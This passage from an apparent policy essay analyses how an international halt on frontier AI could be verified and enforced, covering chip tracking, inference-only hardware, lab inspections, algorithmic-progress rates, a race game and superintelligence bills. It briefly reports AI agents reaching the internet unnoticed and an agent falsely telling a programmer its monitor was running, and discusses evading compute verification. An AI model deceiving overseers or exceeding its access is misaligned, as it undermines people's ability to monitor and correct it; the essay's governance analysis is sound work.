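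Smuggling would be another source of unmonitored chips. If officials record each chip when it leaves the factory, they will notice when one fails to arrive, though they may not be able to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would still work under a lower compute limit, even though a smuggler would need to steal fewer chips. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

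Future chips could be less useful to smugglers. Under one proposal, a chip would run only while it had a valid licence, and the authorities could refuse to renew the licence of a missing chip. Most chips already in use have no such mechanism.

### Training disguised as inference

An operator with declared chips might claim to be answering customers' questions (inference) while secretly training a new model. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that effectively limit the chips to inference. They could also compare the operator's declared work with the power its chips consume.

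Eichengreen and colleagues argue that cheating on this scale would be hard to sustain. An operator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra, and would have to convince everyone that whole time that the chips were doing something like profitable inference. Inspectors could ask for evidence of customers and revenue.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference, because a model practising tasks is mostly running inference, with only occasional updates to its weights. An operator could disguise reinforcement learning more easily than traditional training, in which the chips update the weights constantly.

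Real inference could also break an agreement if the model were doing forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic classifiers on every prompt and answer to look for such work. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the classifiers would have to cover virtually all the relevant clusters to give much confidence, and they could not cover a secret data centre. They would also put a great many innocent conversations under surveillance.

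### An earlier treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP before the MIRI agreement did. It also asked governments to regulate AI systems from 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about a day and a half. Signatories would review the limit at least once a year, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time.

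The 2023 draft covers verification in much less detail. Under it, governments would have reported their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiated later over an international agency and access for independent evaluators. The MIRI agreement adds much of the missing detail, including a maximum size for unmonitored clusters, the tracking of new chips and rules for inspectors.

Miotti also changed his position on the limit. By 2025, he and his co-authors had raised the threshold for the ban a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, in *A Narrow Path*.

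### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing models, but training successors on the new chips would be impractical. The researchers envision a pause of about ten years.

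An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training requires and is specialised for those that inference needs. Some designs go further and build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuit. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but few companies want them because developers replace their leading models so often. A pause would make them a better investment.

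This design would spare inspectors from having to work out what every chip was doing, because a company could not disguise training as inference on hardware that was useless for training. If the chips ran only approved models, people also could not use them to run a stolen or modified model.

However, the world would still be full of older chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that new AI hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old. In the meantime, inspectors would have to find and monitor the existing chips, as they would under the MIRI agreement. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail if the census of these chips isn't complete enough.

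They also warn that the companies behind the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Researchers who needed to train models could declare their work and do it openly at internationally governed "scientific preserves". These sites would need guarding because they would hold some of the last chips that could be used to break the pause.

The hardwired pause does less to stop research by existing models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, says models could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. They might still discover more efficient training methods for someone with a hidden stock of old chips.

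### Inspecting whole laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give each other's inspectors physical access to their leading laboratories. The inspectors could also read, but not alter, internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the computers were doing. Many companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

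Human inspectors could enforce finer distinctions than a compute limit can. They could see whether a training run was meant to improve a model's coding or its resistance to misuse, and permit only the second. They could also examine the research jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs.

Choussat and Khoja compare an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for a run that uses thousands of chips, but less so for research that uses little compute. In 2026, OpenAI's staff had access to all the company's records and still took about eight weeks to discover that its agents had reached the internet. Inspectors would have to search for violations among far more material. Choussat and Khoja suggest using AI agents to help inspectors read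 it, though METR's investigators often found such agents unreliable.

Inspectors could also leak a company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can already steal most of them, so the loss would be small. This may be true of today's companies, but the loss would grow if companies tightened security to keep rivals from catching up, which makes the proposal hard to combine with such security.

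Choussat and Khoja's whole-laboratory inspections could replace much of the complicated technology for checking declared chips, but they cannot find a laboratory that nobody has declared. For that, their plan relies on compute tracking, using chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

### What each plan needs

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training models, running them (inference), and further training finished models. If no dangerous model exists yet, restricting training may be enough. Once one exists, authorities also have to control who runs or modifies it, which is much more intrusive.

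Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which governments act only after serious harm, may therefore need all three kinds of restriction. If algorithms had become efficient enough, it might even have to cover home computers. By contrast, their "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop factories from making new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify this for themselves, and Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough. The moratorium would also prevent people from replacing or expanding the hardware that runs today's models.

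Three published plans depend on different tools. *A Narrow Path* uses licences based on compute limits, and Aguirre's plan relies on controls built into the hardware. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage, needs export controls and good security for weights and algorithms.

The MIRI agreement mainly restricts training and further training. The hardwired pause could restrict inference as well, if its chips ran only approved models. Whole-laboratory inspection could cover all three, but only at companies that let the inspectors in.

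### Which tools exist?

Barnett and colleagues also graded the technology in July 2025. This is a selection from their list:

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| No technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; spotting new chip factories; verifying that a factory has shut down; protecting whistleblowers |
| Needs significant work | Moving chips into a few registered sites; inspecting working chip factories; inference-only chips |
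| No working prototype, or important parts still undefined | Chips that report their own location; usage controls built into chips; automated auditors; monitoring of home computers |

The least developed tools are mostly those that would let governments supervise chips remotely. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might then take another year or two. Chips with built-in networking limits do not exist either, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of what limit would block frontier training while allowing ordinary scientific computing.

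Supporters of an agreement disagree about whether it has to wait for this technology. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the United States cannot yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. Choussat and Khoja think that inspectors with enough access could verify compliance without new inventions. Aaron Scher takes a position between them, acknowledging in a talk summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that some verification methods might not be feasible.

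The dispute over chips at declared sites is mostly about cost. Inspectors can already verify that a data centre is switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Better technology would let the chips keep doing useful work under supervision, which would make an agreement cheaper and easier to accept.

Inspectors have no such fallback for undeclared chips, because they cannot switch off a site they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as dangerous training needs less compute, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. They found that existing proposals focus more on supervising declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

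## How long would a limit on computing power hold?

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would get weaker every year even if everyone obeyed it, because better training methods and better data let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. This is called algorithmic progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that, in this case, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of two to five a year.

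A training run that is harmless at the limit today might therefore be dangerous in a few years. Researchers disagree about how few.

### Three estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted a standard set of texts. They started from a known formula for the prediction error, *L*:

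*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as *N* or *D* grows. To account for improving methods, the researchers let the effective sizes of *N* and *D* grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fitted the growth rate to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), roughly a threefold drop each year.

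This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore misses improvements in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

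*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

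The answer depends on which model family is used. The first two give factors of 5 and 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate implies that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if compute were held fixed. The leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year in total, so freezing compute would cut the speed of progress by less than half if methods kept improving at the same rate under a ban.

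Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests, then tracked the least training compute that had been enough to reach each level of the index. That amount fell by a factor of about 60 per year on a weighted average across the levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median.

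As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The second appeared seven and a half months after the first, took about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance falls roughly 40-fold a year. But his estimates for individual performance levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two models. One critic suspected that a few wastefully trained models had inflated the result. Scher removed them and got estimates of 44 and 16, and the critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. Newer models may also score better partly because developers train them for the tests. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

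### What the rates would do to a treaty

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches a hundredth of its original level after log 100 / log *r* years. The table also applies the rates to GPT-6 Astra, whose training took at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the earlier rough estimate. The last column is about the largest cluster the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored.

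| Yearly drop in compute needed | Years until a capability needs a hundredth | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Astra | Years until 16 H100s could match Astra in a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Governments could lower the limits to keep pace, and the MIRI agreement allows them to. But if algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. After ten years, a single H100 could achieve in about nine hours what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. After 20 years, it would need less than a second, which is absurd, so the trend must slow at some point, but nobody knows when. Unless the trend slows well before the 20-year mark, a compute limit alone cannot sustain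 a halt that might have to last decades.

### Copying and inventing

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catching up to a capability that somebody else has already reached. The two papers by Ho and his co-authors are closer to measuring how much the most advanced models improve through better methods.

Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate. Scher included them because in practice followers will use whatever models exist.

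Both rates matter to a treaty. Catch-up rates indicate how soon a hidden laboratory could build something as good as Astra, and a determined group with access to Astra's answers might well achieve the faster rates in the table. Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how soon anyone could build a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists to copy. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't make the most capable models better.

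### When large experiments are illegal

All three estimates come from years when developers could run experiments as large as they could afford. There is good evidence that some of the progress depended on being able to do so.

The threefold rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives several hundred times less. Gundlach and colleagues attribute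 88% of the gains they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

On this account, much of what looked like constant invention came from a couple of old inventions whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips. A compute limit would stop that growth. Developers would also miss some discoveries, since a method that excels only in large runs looks unremarkable in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their experiments were very small, and they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also leave developers with the gains they can already get at that scale.

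*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Peter Barnett, another co-author of the MIRI agreement, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

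Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failed attempts that preceded them and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical compute-intensive innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a limit at that level might then begin to hold back such innovations.

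The history of the transformer suggests how both papers could be right. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in about an hour and a half. Researchers could still have invented the transformer under a ban on large training runs, but they might not have found out how good it was.

Progress under a ban could therefore be much slower than in the past, and a ban would also drive away most of the funding. Two things could reduce the slowdown. Barnett points out that researchers who are short of compute would look for methods that need less of it, and these methods would do the most to undermine a compute limit. Epoch AI's article argues that most of the measured progress may come from better training data, which might depend less on large experiments. A slowdown seems likely, but relying on one in a treaty would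 be risky because nobody has measured how large it would be.

### The case for restricting research

Because of this risk, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They give three reasons.

One reason is the steady erosion in the table. If it continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were feasible. Another is that progress sometimes jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors could see a steady decline coming and adjust the limits, but a jump might give them no warning. The last reason is that somebody might find a way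 to build AI that hardly depends on compute, in which case counting chips would be useless.

Reasoning models, a more recent jump, already fit this pattern. They work through a problem at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to inference, where a limit on training runs does not apply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

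Governments would enforce a research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs that the agreement permits. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

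*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that nobody can stop people from thinking, but estimates that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. It offers no evidence for that figure, but a ban that deterred far fewer people could still be worth having. If a ban slowed the yearly drop in the compute needed for a given capability from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold drop would take about 11 years instead of four.

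### Objections to a research ban

Research is much harder to define than a chip. Suppose a hospital's software team finds a way to train its image-recognition program with half the memory. The same trick might help someone train a language model, and the team may not know that. If better data is the main source of progress, a ban would also have to cover some work on cleaning and selecting text. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be narrow outside AI but accept that they may have to be somewhat broad within it.

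Research is also harder to watch. The quarter of Barnett's innovations that needed almost no computation would have left little trace in any data centre. Inspectors would have to watch people instead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse this tracking for authoritarian ends. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear weapon also requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, whereas a forbidden algorithm may exist only in a notebook. Still, without a research ban, governments might eventually have to monitor everyone who owns a powerful computer, which would affect far more people than monitoring some tens of thousands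 of specialists.

The most awkward objection to a research ban is that it would also restrict safety research, since the same technique can make a model both better behaved and more capable. This is a serious problem for the MIRI agreement because one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving its problems. A broad ban would slow the research needed to meet that condition, while a narrow one would allow methods that weaken the compute limit.

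This objection is a reason to draft the research ban carefully, perhaps with a list of protected safety topics. The ban is still needed because, without any limit on research, a long halt would depend on algorithmic progress slowing on its own.

### Is the window closing?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they believed their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it then. They warned that advances in AI could make it less effective, and there have been several advances since.

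The strongest models have improved, and the agreement would let people keep using them. Open-weight models have also stayed only months behind the best closed models, so a halt that began in September 2026 would have left much better models on private computers than one that began a year earlier. People with those computers could study the models, train them further or use them to train smaller models without a large training run.

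AI systems have also begun to contribute to algorithmic progress. IFP describes a long-running experiment at Anthropic in which the company's models now significantly outperform people at making AI training faster when both are given the same amount of time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter based partly on the claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP finds some empirical support for that claim but says much less is known about how far automation would speed up progress.

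How long a limit would hold depends partly on the returns to research effort. If doubling the total effort put into AI research more than doubles training efficiency, each improvement helps to produce a larger one and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's article expects a shortage of compute to hold automated researchers back, for the same reasons that Gundlach and colleagues give. Even so, it puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a single year, once AI research is automated, at around 15%, and no schedule for lowering a compute limit could keep up with a gain that fast.

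A precursor system that could do such research would change what a treaty has to control. Suppose a company has already trained one when a ban on large training runs takes effect. The company stops training but keeps running thousands of copies of the model, which is legal because the ban doesn't cover inference. The copies find a training method that needs a tenth of the compute. A hidden site with 1,000 chips can then do what used to take 10,000. Governments that act after such a system exists will therefore have to control who runs it and for what purpose, as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period already does on a small scale.

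It is uncertain whether today's models have reached this point, and outsiders have few ways to find out. The case for compute limits has weakened since November 2025, but it has not collapsed, because training a model like Astra still takes a vast and conspicuous data centre. An agreement signed now should probably restrict using the most capable models for AI research, as well as training new ones. Restricting use is feasible while the models' weights stay in a few guarded data centres. Once a model that can automate AI research is available for download, the rule would have to cover every computer able to run it.

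## Would rival states and companies agree to stop, and keep to it?

A moratorium could fail even with excellent inspectors, because governments would rather race. Each government would have to weigh what it could gain from a superintelligence against the chance that nobody could control it, and guess what its rivals would do.

### A game for two states

Suppose two rival states can each stop or race to build a superintelligence. If both stop, each keeps the benefits of today's AI and scores +2. A state that builds a superintelligence and controls it scores +5, and its rival scores −5. If the superintelligence escapes control, both score −100. The chance of that is *q*, whether one state races or both do. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the +5 and −5 average to zero.

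A state that races while its rival stops can therefore expect:

5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 5 − 105*q*

This is more than the 2 it would get from joint stopping only if *q* is below 3/105, or about 3%. The table gives one state's expected score for values of *q* above and below that threshold.

| | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2 | 2 |
| It races, its rival stops | 3.95 | −5.5 |
| Both race | −1 | −10 |
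| It stops, its rival races | −5.95 | −14.5 |

At 1%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets −1 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state would keep a promise to stop unless breaking it carried a penalty.

At 10%, a state that expects its rival to stop should stop too, since racing alone would turn a gain of 2 into a loss of 5.5. Joint stopping is then stable even without a penalty for racing. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because the danger exists either way and it would rather win than lose. Two governments that both fear superintelligence could therefore race to build it only because neither trusts the other to stop.

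A government would not need complete trust in its rival to stop, and the more dangerous it thinks the race is, the less trust it needs. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is the better choice when *p* is greater than (5 − 5*q*)/(2 + 100*q*). This threshold is 68% if *q* is 5%, 38% if *q* is 10%, and 18% if *q* is 20%.

An agreement still requires both governments to believe the risk is serious, and each to be confident that the other is acting on that belief. If one puts *q* at 10% and the other at 1%, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this.

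The scores are only illustrative, and changing them moves the threshold a lot. If controlling a superintelligence were worth +50 instead of +5, racing alone would be the better choice up to a *q* of 32%. If control stayed at +5 but the catastrophe counted as −1,000, racing alone would be better only up to about 0.3%.

The game also treats *q* as fixed, but haste would probably raise it. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the fewer the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can increase it too, since a team that knows how far behind it is also knows how many precautions it has to drop to catch up. So although inspections that confirm a halt are valuable, ones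 that only reveal who is ahead could make a race worse.

### What the players seem to believe

Most published estimates of the risk are well above 3%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Common Dreams reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. These estimates are for slightly different events, and none is exactly an estimate of *q*, but a government that believed any of them should prefer joint stopping in this game.

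The people who give such estimates often keep building, just as players in the game do when they expect others to race, though it looks hypocritical. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

Companies could promise one another to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge. Even when promises are sincere, the chance that every company keeps its word falls as more companies join. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all six would do so is 53%.

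A government can keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones by punishing any company in its country that races. No authority can punish the United States or China for racing, so the beliefs of those two governments matter most.

President Trump has described AI in terms that suggest a large prize and a small *q*. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said at the United Nations in September, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same week, he promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

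China's position is harder to read. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping believes AI will "always remain under human control". He might mean that control is assured, which implies a low *q*, or that China intends to insist on it, which could be the basis for an agreement. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

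### Where the politics stand

The best-known appeal for a ban on building superintelligence is a public statement from October 2025. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

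American lawmakers turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its companion, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence;
- pause the development of advanced AI, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the government would adjust every year;
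- create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose rules would have to be in place before the pause could end;
- make it American policy to seek agreements that stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.

During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their assets, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

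The pause would have no fixed length, because it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president could prolong it by delaying appointments, or end it early by rushing them through and approving weak rules.

Several people who work on AI have backed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", had already shown how widely such worries are shared in the industry. Other campaigners are more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for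 "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

Neither version of the bill has left committee. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive his legislation when the new Congress meets in January. Sponsors have to reintroduce it then because unfinished bills lapse at the end of a Congress.

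A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes much easier to arrange, but it does not make the ban likely to become law before 2029, because Trump could veto it and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. His Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release. Not all Democrats support a ban, either. Voters approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, but Landes notes that their complaints were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

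Opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. Miotti reports that Vice President J. D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders and Bannon as allies against data centres. A future administration that changed course might find votes in both parties.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence and require the government to champion an international ban. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach. Private members' bills like Sobel's seldom become law without government help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day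 On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, and it was unlikely to get much further.

Diplomacy has produced talks but no halt. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring in September that AI must stay under human control. That is a modest commitment, since hardly any government would say the opposite. Axios and Reuters report that after Trump met Xi in Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The channel could still matter a great deal, because if the two governments tell each other honestly about escapes and near misses, they may gradually come to similar views of *q*.

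### What exactly would the law ban?

A legal ban needs a definition that a court can apply to an actual system. The sponsors of the American bill have already narrowed their definition once.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra the same day. A prosecutor could have made a reasonable case that Astra was already illegal under this wording, since it can write software, solve hard mathematics and answer legal questions at least as well as most people.

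The version the sponsors announced when they introduced the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, but no longer one that merely matches people.

This still leaves open which humans the court should use for comparison. Today's best models arguably exceed a randomly chosen adult in most academic subjects, so the ban may already cover existing products if that is the comparison. If the court compares them with the leading specialist in each occupation, the ban covers none of them, because they do not exceed those specialists in most occupations. "Most" also sets a lower bar than the usual definitions of superintelligence. A system that was better than people in 60% of domains and very poor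 in the rest would be illegal, though few researchers would call it a superintelligence.

The bill's separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is a more immediate problem. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing models do deceive people. In October, one of OpenAI's agents falsely told a programmer that it had left its monitor running. If the courts read "deceive" broadly, this clause could ban most current chatbots, so the department would have to decide how serious a deception must be to count. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair some systems instead of scrapping them.

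The sponsors also want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would be useful if inspectors found one on a disk before anyone ran it, but if containment is as hopeless as supporters of a ban usually believe, it would be too late to destroy a system that was already running.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get around the human authorities responsible. This definition doesn't compare AI with people, and it is closer to what people fear. But the definition could include a narrow hacking program that disabled a police network, and it would be hard to prove in advance that a system had such a capability without letting it try.

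Some opponents of a ban consider these difficulties decisive. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent, so a broad ban would stop all improvement of AI models. He would instead apply existing laws against hacking and fraud to AI.

Raus is right that a vague crime with a 20-year sentence is bad law, because companies would either stay far below an uncertain line or hire lawyers to argue about where it was. The bill avoids this problem by setting a threshold of 10²⁵, which Astra exceeds. Like a speed limit, the threshold can be enforced without proving that a violation would have caused harm. An earlier bill before the U.S. Congress set the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶, so lawmakers disagree about the limit, but both numbers are clear enough to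 enforce. Enforcing existing laws instead would not deter harms that leave nobody able to prosecute.

Two countries would also have to adopt the same definition of superintelligence, which may be hard. Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in government documents wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Under that usage, a treaty banning superintelligence would ban every chatbot. Negotiators would do better to specify quantities of compute in the operative clauses instead of using the word.

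### A lead of six months

Casar acknowledges that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Raus thinks China would ignore such an agreement, so the United States would be restricting only itself.

Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, largely accept the point about acting alone. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

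These are times for catching up with the leader, and a follower that had relied on copying would probably slow down once it had nobody left to copy. The American lead may also have shrunk since the estimate appeared in November 2025. Either way, if one country stopped permanently and others carried on, that would not prevent superintelligence for long.

A temporary halt could still be useful as an opening offer. If one state in the two-state game stops first and lets the other see it, the second should stop too as long as *q* is above 3%, because joint stopping is worth 2 and racing alone is worth less. Going first solves the problem of trust, provided that both governments believe the risk is serious and that the first can start again if the second does not follow. A country with a six-month lead could stop for three months, watch what its rival did, and resume while still ahead.

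But if the rival thinks *q* is 1%, it will use those three months to catch up, so the United States would need some idea of what the Chinese government believes *q* to be before making such an offer.

### What made earlier agreements hold

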